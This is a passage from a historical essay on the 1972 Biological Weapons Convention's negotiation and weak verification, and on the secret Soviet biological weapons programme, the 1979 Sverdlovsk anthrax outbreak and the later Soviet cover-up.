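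A week before Mulley presented the British draft, the American delegate, James Leonard, told the committee that his government was "not clear in our own minds" about a treaty on biological weapons alone. The November renunciation ended that doubt, and the United States backed the draft.

### The Soviet objection and the Soviet reversal

The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty banning both chemical and biological weapons, and they submitted a draft to the UN General Assembly in September 1969. In April 1970, Poland's deputy foreign minister, Józef Winiewicz, explained why they were suspicious of a separate biological treaty, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Sixty-Fourth Meeting* (1970). He said that nobody had discussed banning biological weapons alone until the United States was accused of using chemical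 weapons in Vietnam. He also argued that a separate treaty would address the wrong danger, since everyone agreed that biological warfare was unlikely, while chemical warfare was already happening.

On 2 September 1970, the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, accused the United States of separating biological from chemical weapons so that it could keep chemical weapons and use them whenever it considered this necessary (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-Third Meeting*, 1970). He was partly right, since Laird had separated the two programmes partly to protect the chemical one. Twelve states outside the two blocs, including India, Mexico and Sweden, also wanted a single treaty covering both. They thought verification was important and proposed combining national and international measures.

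Seven months later, on 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union gave way and, with six allies, submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger the same day, attributed the change partly to a Soviet assumption that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. The timing makes this doubtful, because the concession came within days of news of a delay in the Senate. American and British delegates had expected such delays to hold up any Soviet concession, according to a UN official in Geneva who wrote to Meselson on 6 April (letter in the Meselson CBW Archive).

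According to this official, the Soviet bloc's explanation was that the West refused to ban chemical weapons and that a partial agreement was better than none. The British delegate Lord Chalfont had made the same argument a year earlier, and Winiewicz had criticised him for it. Mexico, Sweden and even Japan, an American ally, were annoyed that the Soviet Union had abandoned the common position.

The United States agreed to negotiate on the basis of the Soviet text, and on 5 August the two powers submitted identical drafts. The next day, a *Financial Times* headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* reported that Britain had refused to sponsor the text. After further amendments, twelve states, including Britain, sponsored a revised version on 28 September. The General Assembly commended it on 16 December by 110 votes to none, and the convention opened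 for signature on 10 April 1972.

### What the British draft had offered

Writers disagree about what was cut from the British draft in these negotiations, though the texts largely settle the question. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, holds that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted two key provisions, on-site verification and a ban on research. His claim appears in CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary of his paper. Jonathan Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan say the British draft offered only procedures for investigation by the United Nations.

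| | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Express ban | No express ban, though the preamble states the aim of excluding use |
| Research | Ban on research aimed at production | No ban on research, but a ban on development |
| Complaint that a state has used the weapon | The UN Secretary-General investigates and reports to the Security Council | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
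| Complaint of secret production | The Security Council decides whether to investigate | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| Routine inspections | None | None |

Leitenberg is right about research, but Tucker and Mahan are closer to the text on verification. The draft created no inspectorate and no routine visits. It obliged parties to cooperate fully with the Secretary-General "and his authorised representatives" in any investigation, which might well have involved a site visit. Perhaps Leitenberg had this in mind. But the final convention also obliges parties to cooperate with any investigation the Security Council starts, and Winiewicz said in 1970 that an on-site inspection should take place whenever the Council decided on it. Kissinger told Nixon in spring 1971 that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification.

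The negotiators removed an important safeguard against the veto. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could block its decisions. Britain had attached a draft resolution in which the Council would ask the Secretary-General to prepare to investigate any alleged use "without delay". The Council would have voted once, before anyone was accused. After that, a permanent member could still have blocked punishment, but it could not have stopped the Secretary-General from collecting the facts.

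This safeguard covered only use. Under the British draft, a state that suspected another of secretly producing anthrax would also have had to go to the Security Council, where the suspect could have vetoed an inquiry. Even if the British text had survived intact, it would have done almost nothing to expose the Soviet Union's later violation.

In Parliament, the minister Joseph Godber said the new text differed from the British version mainly on the express ban on use and the Secretary-General's role, and called it the best available compromise (Hansard, 1971). The Secretary-General's role later returned outside the convention, when the Security Council and General Assembly endorsed a mechanism in 1988 for him to investigate alleged use of chemical and biological weapons (The Trench, *Meaning of Emergency Assistance*, 2018).

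### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, make, acquire or keep germs or toxins of a kind, or in an amount, that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also gives up any bomb, sprayer or other device built to spread them in war or with hostile intent.

Article I of the convention bans biological agents according to their purpose, without listing forbidden germs or setting a permitted quantity. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Laboratories need dangerous organisms to make vaccines and diagnose disease, so banning the organisms would have harmed medicine. A list would also have gone out of date. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) points out that the wording covers agents and techniques that scientists had not yet invented.

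But a ban that depends on purpose is very hard to check. An inspector who finds a banned missile has found a violation, but a tank of anthrax bacteria may be there to make livestock vaccine, which is legal. The evidence of purpose is mostly in orders, budgets and the intentions of the staff, or in details such as whether anyone is buying the vaccine.

The size of a stockpile is also a poor guide, because bacteria multiply. If a culture doubles every hour and has enough nutrients, one gram becomes about a kilogram in ten hours, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A state could therefore keep a stock small enough for any laboratory and still be close to breakout, provided it had large fermentation tanks, which breweries and drug companies also have. Bombs and spray tanks built for germs are better evidence, but a state can wait to build them until it wants to use them.

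When a treaty defines weapons by their purpose, inspectors are more likely both to clear real weapons plants and to accuse innocent facilities, the two kinds of error Lippitz and Strait described.

Allowing defensive work also made verification harder. Negotiators added the word "protective" to Article I at the suggestion of the Netherlands and Italy, according to the report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971). The United States and the Soviet Union both stated that the word only allowed work on protecting people and gave no excuse for evading the ban. But researchers testing a mask or a detector may need to make an agent and spray it, much as a weapons designer would.

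The negotiators also left out the modest step of requiring declarations. Article II gave parties nine months to destroy their weapons or turn them to peaceful use. Canada and Morocco proposed that states notify the treaty's depositaries (the governments that hold its official documents) of what they had done. The American and Soviet delegates called on parties to give notice, but the final text does not require it. Without declarations, inspectors would have had no list of sites to start from.

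### Consultation, complaint and withdrawal

Article V deals with the early stage of a suspicion. Parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem, and they may do so through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. Eleven states outside the two blocs proposed the wording on international procedures. The text does not specify which procedures are appropriate, who may start them or what happens if the suspected state does not respond.

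If consultation fails, a party that "finds" another in breach may complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It should supply all possible evidence, and the Council may then investigate. The accuser therefore needs good evidence to get an investigation, but for a weapon that satellites can hardly detect, an investigation may be the only way to get it. Complaining is easier for states with large intelligence services, and permanent members of the Council are better placed to resist a complaint.

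Winiewicz admitted in 1970 that some delegations disliked relying on the Security Council because of the veto, but replied that nobody had yet worked out a better system of security. He also promised that a violator "would have no chance of escaping sanctions", which was plainly untrue of a violator with a veto. False accusers can also use the procedure. The Lieber Institute observes that it became prominent when Russia made false allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, because the convention provides no independent way to establish the facts.

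Article XIII makes the convention permanent but lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to its subject have jeopardised the country's supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, traces this wording to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A state that discovered a rival's arsenal could use the clause to rearm lawfully, but withdrawing would only have drawn attention to a state that had decided to cheat.

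### Why both sides accepted this

Other treaties of the period provided for much more verification. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that Latin America's nuclear-free zone had its own agency, and that the American-Soviet agreements on long-range missiles provided for monitoring by national technical means. Negotiators in 1971 therefore knew how to write verification into a treaty but chose not to for the Biological Weapons Convention.

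Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that on-site verification "could not possibly be effective without also being extraordinarily intrusive", for the United States as well as for the Soviet Union. US agencies considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate" for weapons of questionable use. But the only attainable system may still be a bad one. The argument depends on the claim that the weapons were of little use, because only then would a low chance of detecting violations matter so little.

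The United States had also renounced biological weapons, though it did not finish destroying its stockpile until 1972. A treaty would bind other countries to a policy it was already following, so even a weak promise from them looked like a gain. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep the arsenal, and in 1969 they objected that nobody could check on the Soviet Union. They helped work out the negotiating instructions in 1971, after Nixon had renounced the weapons.

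Roshchin accused the Americans of inconsistency because they accepted complaints to the Security Council in the British draft but called the same procedure inadequate when the Soviet bloc put it in a treaty that also covered chemical weapons. The American position makes sense if chemical weapons had more military value than biological ones. According to the U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, American negotiators argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and that many states kept them as a deterrent. Such states would want reliable assurance before giving them up.

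Moscow had long treated inspection as a cover for espionage, including in the test ban talks of the early 1960s. Its position had not changed by 1971, when the Soviet delegation in Geneva offered to ban underground nuclear tests if each side relied on its own means of detection. In public, the Soviet bloc used friendlier terms to argue for weak verification of a ban on germ and chemical weapons. Winiewicz said that verification was meant to build mutual trust and that the search for perfect methods should not hold up progress. This argument would have suited a government that planned to keep its biological weapons as well as one that feared espionage, and it is impossible to tell from the speeches in Geneva which motive mattered more.

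The Soviet government wanted the treaty, or at least the signing ceremony. In the U.S. State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin presses Kissinger for an answer on whether Nixon will attend the signing.

Coe and Vaynman's model fits the lack of inspections well. Checking a ban defined by purpose would have required access to laboratories and vaccine plants throughout the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither country would allow that much access. The model predicts no deal in such a case. The two governments reached one anyway because the Americans expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated, and the Soviet Union gave up little by signing a promise that nobody could check.

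### France and China

The French representative abstained in the General Assembly. He thought the convention had inadequate international controls and might weaken the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons. France banned biological weapons by domestic law in June 1972, so it was not trying to keep an arsenal of its own, which makes its objection harder to dismiss.

China took no part in the negotiations and did not sign. In 1972 its representative at the General Assembly called the convention a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons. France and China joined in 1984. The convention still had no inspections at that point, and later attempts to add them failed.

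### Iklé's conditions

In the United States, ratification took nearly three years because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held up the convention while it argued with the administration over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. When the committee took up both treaties on 10 December 1974, the administration's witness was Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He had to recommend a treaty under which states might never detect a violation, thirteen years after he had asked what they would do once they detected one.

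He did not hide the problem. Verification in "relatively closed societies" was difficult, said Iklé, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, and particularly so for the ban on development. He gave three reasons for joining all the same, which we can restate as conditions for accepting a ban that is hard to verify:

1. The weapon has so little military value that giving it up costs no useful option. Iklé called the military utility of biological weapons "dubious at best", because their effects were unpredictable and armies had no experience with them.
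2. The weapon is particularly repugnant on moral grounds.
3. Wide membership can discourage a competition that states might otherwise enter out of fear. Iklé worried that advances in biology would make governments suspicious of one another and drive open research into secrecy.

The United States had already destroyed its stockpile, which also helped Iklé's case for joining the convention. Staying out would only have released other countries from a promise. He then warned that the convention's limited verifiability "should not be misconstrued as a precedent" for agreements where "these special conditions would not obtain".

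The first condition matters most. Iklé himself argued that verifiability was "less important" because the ban removed no viable option. His evidence for the condition was thin. The Pacific trials had shown that germ clouds could behave fairly predictably. It was also wrong to say that no military experience existed, since Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. More seriously, he was describing the weapons' value to the United States, but the temptation to cheat depends on their value to the potential cheat, and the Soviet leadership might not have shared the Pentagon's opinion. Anyone applying this condition to another weapon should ask whether every likely violator thinks the weapon nearly useless, and how badly a secret arsenal would hurt the states that had kept their word.

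Moral repugnance is a weaker support. It makes getting caught more damaging and may stop some governments from starting a programme at all, but it does not help anyone find a hidden laboratory. The third condition is more persuasive for countries that had no programme but might have started one because they suspected their neighbours. A widely accepted ban gave them a reason to wait, and 110 states had signed by the time Iklé testified. The ban was less useful against a rival already committed to the weapon.

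Iklé's statement did not answer his old question about how to respond to a violation, but the senators do not seem to have minded. The committee approved both treaties unanimously, and the full Senate did the same on 16 December. President Gerald Ford signed the instruments of ratification on 22 January 1975, and the convention came into force on 26 March. Parties then had nine months, until 26 December, to destroy any remaining weapons. In January 1976 the heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified to the president that they were in full compliance, though the convention did not require any government to give the other parties such an assurance.

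## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

When the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it stated that it had no biological weapons. It was in fact rapidly expanding a programme that dated from 1928. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has undertaken.

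Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from former weapons scientists. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of them, along with dozens of other people, for their 2012 history. Russian archives on the subject are still closed, and the scientists lacked the clearance to learn how the country's leaders made their decisions. They could therefore describe how the programme worked much better than they could explain why it existed.

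### A weapons programme with a civilian cover

Leitenberg's CISSM paper dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and describes a top-secret 1971 edict that made military biotechnology a priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. The Soviet government was therefore negotiating the ban and planning to violate it in the same year, though its diplomats may not have known. According to Zilinskas, the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal.

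The expanded programme was meant to use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were just developing, to make germs better suited to war. Several organisations shared the work.

| Organisation | Public role | Role in the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministry of Defence, 15th Directorate** | None | Directed the programme and ran the military institutes |
| **Biopreparat** | Civilian biotechnology | Research, development and production, under the 15th Directorate |
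| **Ministry of Agriculture** | Animal and plant health | Weapons against livestock and crops |
| **Ministry of Health** | Public health and plague control | Supporting research |
| **Academy of Sciences** | Basic research | Supporting research |
| **Military-Industrial Commission** | Oversight of the arms industry | Oversight and political support |

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were plants that would start production on order if the leadership expected a major war. These plants gave the Soviet Union a breakout capacity, so it did not have to store all the weapons it planned to use.

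Biopreparat worked as a cover because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Biopreparat's institutes also did some real civilian work. Local people and junior staff were told that an institute did civilian research. Others were told that it worked on defences against germ attacks, as the convention allows. Only employees with a special clearance were officially told that the purpose was offensive. The military institutes were harder to pass off as civilian or defensive, and they stayed closed.

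Estimates of the programme's size depend on who is counted. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) gives tens of thousands of employees across the whole network at its peak. That figure must include many people who made ordinary medicines or believed they were working on defence. Far fewer people officially knew the programme's purpose. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had the necessary clearance. Many of the others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for.

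### Scientists who asked for weapons

In the late 1960s, Zilinskas writes, a faction in the Soviet Ministry of Defence considered the existing biological weapons programme ineffective and thought that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Nixon's officials reached the same conclusion about the American arsenal. But two influential men in Moscow, one of them a leading scientist, argued for expanding the Soviet programme.

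The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology lagged well behind the West's. Until 1964 the government had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists understood the new molecular biology. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up, which would be very expensive.

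He apparently decided that the military was the best place to get it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that the new biology was vital to national defence. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the academy, who said Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's letter to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Former colleagues quote Ovchinnikov as saying that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine. Still, nearly all the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win support for the programme, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons research.

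His ally in the armed forces was Yefim Smirnov, a general and physician who ran the biological programme from the 1950s until 1985. Smirnov needed a reply to the officers who thought his programme was useless, and he found one in genetic engineering. Brezhnev left most military decisions to the generals, so Zilinskas thinks the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body, probably made this one.

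AI researchers wrote in 2015 that biologists had supported the ban on biological weapons. That was true of many American biologists, but some of the most powerful Soviet biologists promoted the weapons while diplomats were negotiating the ban. Leitenberg names a small group of senior academy scientists among those who kept the programme going after the convention took effect.

Meselson and Ovchinnikov both had personal access to powerful people and argued from national security. But Meselson's research did not depend on the outcome, whereas Ovchinnikov's whole discipline stood to gain new institutes. Soviet scientists also had only one patron, the state, and those who disapproved could not organise a public petition or brief reporters. Scientists therefore do not oppose a weapon simply because they are scientists, and their influence on it depends heavily on who pays for their work and whether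 they are free to object.

### What the weapons were for

The military reasons are less clear. Around 1970 the General Staff believed the United States was ahead in the strategic balance. It also worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Former weapons scientists suggested to Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the Soviet Union might have used germs against the survivors of a nuclear war, or to offset China's much larger population. If generals thought this way, they saw a use for biological weapons that American planners did not, and Iklé's first condition for accepting the ban, that the weapon had little military value, did not hold for the Soviet Union.

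But the scientists were guessing from conversations with military colleagues, and the weapons did not fit the theory well. According to Leitenberg, the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a long-range missile that could carry germs. That left Europe and China as targets. Zilinskas notes that a two-volume American study, based largely on interviews with former Soviet planners, contains no mention of biology. Secrecy may explain the omission. The programme may also have grown because scientists and officials wanted it to, without any firm plan for using what it made.

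Another possible motive was the belief that the American renunciation was a hoax. KGB officers regularly told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. The buildings were still much as the Army had left them, and a tour of closed laboratories could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere. Officials in Moscow later claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

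Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help generals get funding. Soviet officials also misread what Americans published. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article on weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would have signalled official approval, and Soviet readers probably assumed the American one did too.

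### The dispute over American deception

American agencies had encouraged some of these suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, they added the claim that it was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

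Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that this deception mattered. He described how false reports reached Moscow through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, and linked them to the Soviet leadership's decision in January 1973 to step up its biological work. Someone in Moscow arguing for a bigger programme would have welcomed secret evidence that the Americans were cheating.

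Leitenberg called the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concluded that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The former officials and weapons scientists he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work, and the false reports do not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

The papers are weak evidence because they begin fifteen years after the decision. The dates also fit Garthoff's argument better than they first appear to. The operation ended well before January 1973, but it was active while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case, and it is unclear whether the Americans ever corrected the story they had planted. Leitenberg was less categorical in the 2012 history, where he and Zilinskas wrote that a mistaken belief in continued American production "may have led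 to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme.

The FBI's false reports probably had a modest effect. Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology and Smirnov wanted to save his programme, so neither needed the reports to motivate him. But the reports would have made it harder for sceptical officers to argue that the Americans had really stopped. Credible inspections might have helped those officers make their case, though they would also have exposed Soviet laboratories.

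### Sverdlovsk

Foreign governments suspected the Soviet programme from the start, although writers sometimes call it undetected. In a 1938 speech, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an aggressor who used them first. After the Second World War, two captured German intelligence officers told the Americans what they had learned about Soviet germ laboratories from prisoners of war. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson 1988) recalls that by the late 1970s American newspapers had named several Soviet cities with suspected biological weapons facilities, including Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. But Western governments lacked reliable information on the size and purpose of the work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on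 the subject in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value.

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Rumours of the outbreak took months to reach the West. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the CIA reported in October an émigré's story of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a germ warfare institute, but found too little evidence to attribute them to illegal weapons. When more detailed reports appeared in early 1980, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

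By March 1980, American intelligence agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active biological weapons programme in Sverdlovsk. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* argued that the number of victims implied more anthrax than any peaceful purpose could justify, which is the test in Article I of the convention. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but dissented because it saw no adequate proof of current production.

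That month the American embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet government what had happened. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. This was possible, since anthrax occurred naturally among livestock in the region. A State Department spokesman called the explanation "plausible", according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, but senior officials later said they were not satisfied. The Americans also raised the outbreak at the convention's review conference in Geneva. In a statement headed "A Germ of Lying", the Soviet news agency TASS accused them of undermining the 1972 treaty.

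The CIA asked Meselson to look at the evidence, and he was unconvinced by the official American theory, mainly because of the timing. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he explained that textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days, yet new patients had kept arriving for about six weeks. A single cloud of spores should have made everyone ill within two weeks, whereas people might keep eating bad meat for much longer. Government analysts had noticed the same problem and explained it by supposing that some victims inhaled spores and others later ate contaminated beef. Meselson also noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, but he thought a road might explain this.

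He was more sceptical because, in the wider dispute over Soviet compliance, he had helped to show that the same agencies' evidence for the "Yellow Rain" accusations was poor. In August 1986 he met Soviet doctors in Moscow who had treated the Sverdlovsk patients. Two of them visited the United States with a colleague in April 1988 and presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, with 64 deaths, and showed photographs from autopsies.

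That September, in the Federation of American Scientists' journal, Meselson called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, though he also wanted further study. An editorial in the same issue described the American evidence as "largely discredited". In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

He was wrong, and some people in Sverdlovsk had known this all along. Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he recognised at once from the pattern of cases that the source was airborne. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB agents took medical records from his office. Meselson told the same newspaper, "You can concoct a completely crazy story and make it plausible".

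### How a map settled the question

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. By then there was evidence against the meat story. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that local pathologists' autopsy material showed the victims had inhaled the spores. It was still unclear where the spores had come from.

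Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, investigated the outbreak by working out where the victims had been. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, along with pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and names and dates from gravestones. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives, about where each patient had lived and worked. This gave them data on 77 patients, 66 who died and 11 who survived.

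The investigators knew where 66 of the 77 victims lived and worked, and they mapped each person's probable daytime location in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six people had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip.

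The team then had to find the day of exposure. Five patients lived and worked well away from the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, and those classes began on Monday 2 April. Records from the nearby airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom came from that direction again in April. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away. The first people and animals became ill two or three days after 2 April. Contaminated meat could hardly have produced a pattern that followed the wind so closely.

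The remaining question was why new cases had kept appearing for six weeks, which had misled Meselson in 1980. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, one of the patients who died did not fall ill for 43 days. But old experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can stay alive in the lungs for many weeks, and some animals fell ill only after about 90 days. The textbook incubation period was based on very few human cases. Meselson and the government analysts had both relied on it, so they had needed contaminated meat to explain the later cases.

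The study proved where the anthrax came from but not that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. A leak that small could have come from vaccine research, which Article I permits. American intelligence analysts thought that pounds of spores had escaped, and a veteran of the American weapons programme said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The evidence of a violation comes from people in the Soviet programme, who later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at a plant producing anthrax.

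The death toll is still uncertain. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives an official Soviet figure of 66, witnesses' estimates of about 105, and one report of as many as a thousand. It is difficult to choose between them because the hospital records were lost, but the compensation list, the graves and the autopsies agree closely, which makes the lower figures more likely.

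### The defectors and the Kremlin papers

In late October 1989 Pasechnik defected to Britain and began to give an insider's account of how the whole Biopreparat system fitted together. Until then, Western officials had argued mainly about one accident at one site.

Soviet officials realised what he could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes their internal papers, which Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, had kept. A note dated 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes, although the note contains hints of a connection with the military compound.

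On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a cautious proposal. The government would tell the West that it was investigating the outbreak, and it might exchange some information with the United States. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He insisted there had been no accident and warned that an exchange would contradict every previous Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the offending passage and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information even to the proposal's recipients.

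Yazov's objection shows how the cover-up sustained itself. After fifteen years of denials, even a small admission about Sverdlovsk would have made people ask what else was untrue. The officials who wanted more openness were also at a disadvantage because they were not supposed to know the facts.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, saying they had information about a large secret programme. The following day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev with a very selective account of the programme and claimed that the United States had one too. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, their president and the world. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, later recalled taking the official reply to Karpov, who said he knew none of it was true.

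Gorbachev took part in this deception, though he may also have been a victim of it. Leitenberg finds it certain from the Politburo papers that he knew of an illegal offensive programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did the same. In late July 1990 officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft what Shevardnadze should say to the American secretary of state, James Baker. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He seems to have regretted it, since he alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying was "always unproductive".

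Senior American and British officials privately pressed the Soviet leadership about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev was losing power at home, and they needed his cooperation on German reunification and on much larger arms agreements. Iklé had predicted in 1960 that a government might not want to risk its long-term policies over one violation, as happened here. The protests led to a first visit to Soviet sites in January 1991 but did not end the programme.

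In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who led the new Russian government, told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the outbreak had a military cause. Alibekov defected to the United States that autumn and became known as Ken Alibek. He had been more senior than Pasechnik and could describe more of the programme. Wampler and Blanton note that the programme was bigger than the Reagan administration had alleged.

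Russia has since taken back the admission. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the directorate responsible for defence against biological weapons, said that the Sverdlovsk facility had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He claimed that a computer analysis had pointed to sabotage by someone who wanted to compromise the institute. Under Vladimir Putin, the official position has been that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

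### What the violation proves

The Soviet Union was not caught in the act in the 1970s, but from 1980 the American government was fairly sure that it was cheating, and from 1989 it had an inside witness. Detection failed to deter because no government penalized the violation, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. Under the rule that a state complies only if p × L > G, the probability of detection p was far from negligible, but the loss L was close to zero. Better inspections alone would have raised p without changing L.

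The Soviet case proves that a government can join an unverified ban and violate it on an industrial scale for nearly two decades. Nobody can rely on such a ban to restrain a determined military power. The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which enlarged its programme just as the ban came into being. But the programme was more than forty years old by then and would very probably have continued without a treaty. One violation is also weak evidence about the treaty's effect on countries that never started a programme, so some people go too far when they conclude from the Soviet case that the treaty was worthless.

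Britain and the United States had both decided to give up their biological weapons before negotiators agreed the convention, and China, one of the most likely Soviet targets, did not join until 1984. This timing counts against the more serious charge that the convention helped the Soviet Union by disarming its rivals. The convention did make it harder for the United States to rearm when suspicions grew, but American leaders showed little sign of wanting to.

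Still, the Soviet Union benefited from the treaty, because it could appear to be complying and could accuse anyone who raised Sverdlovsk of damaging an important agreement. Zilinskas thinks secrecy also gave it a chance to surprise enemies who had not prepared their defences. H in the earlier calculation is the harm of facing a secret arsenal unprepared. Luckily, no major war came, but H might have been severe for Western Europe if one had, and the countries that joined the convention had no good way of estimating it.

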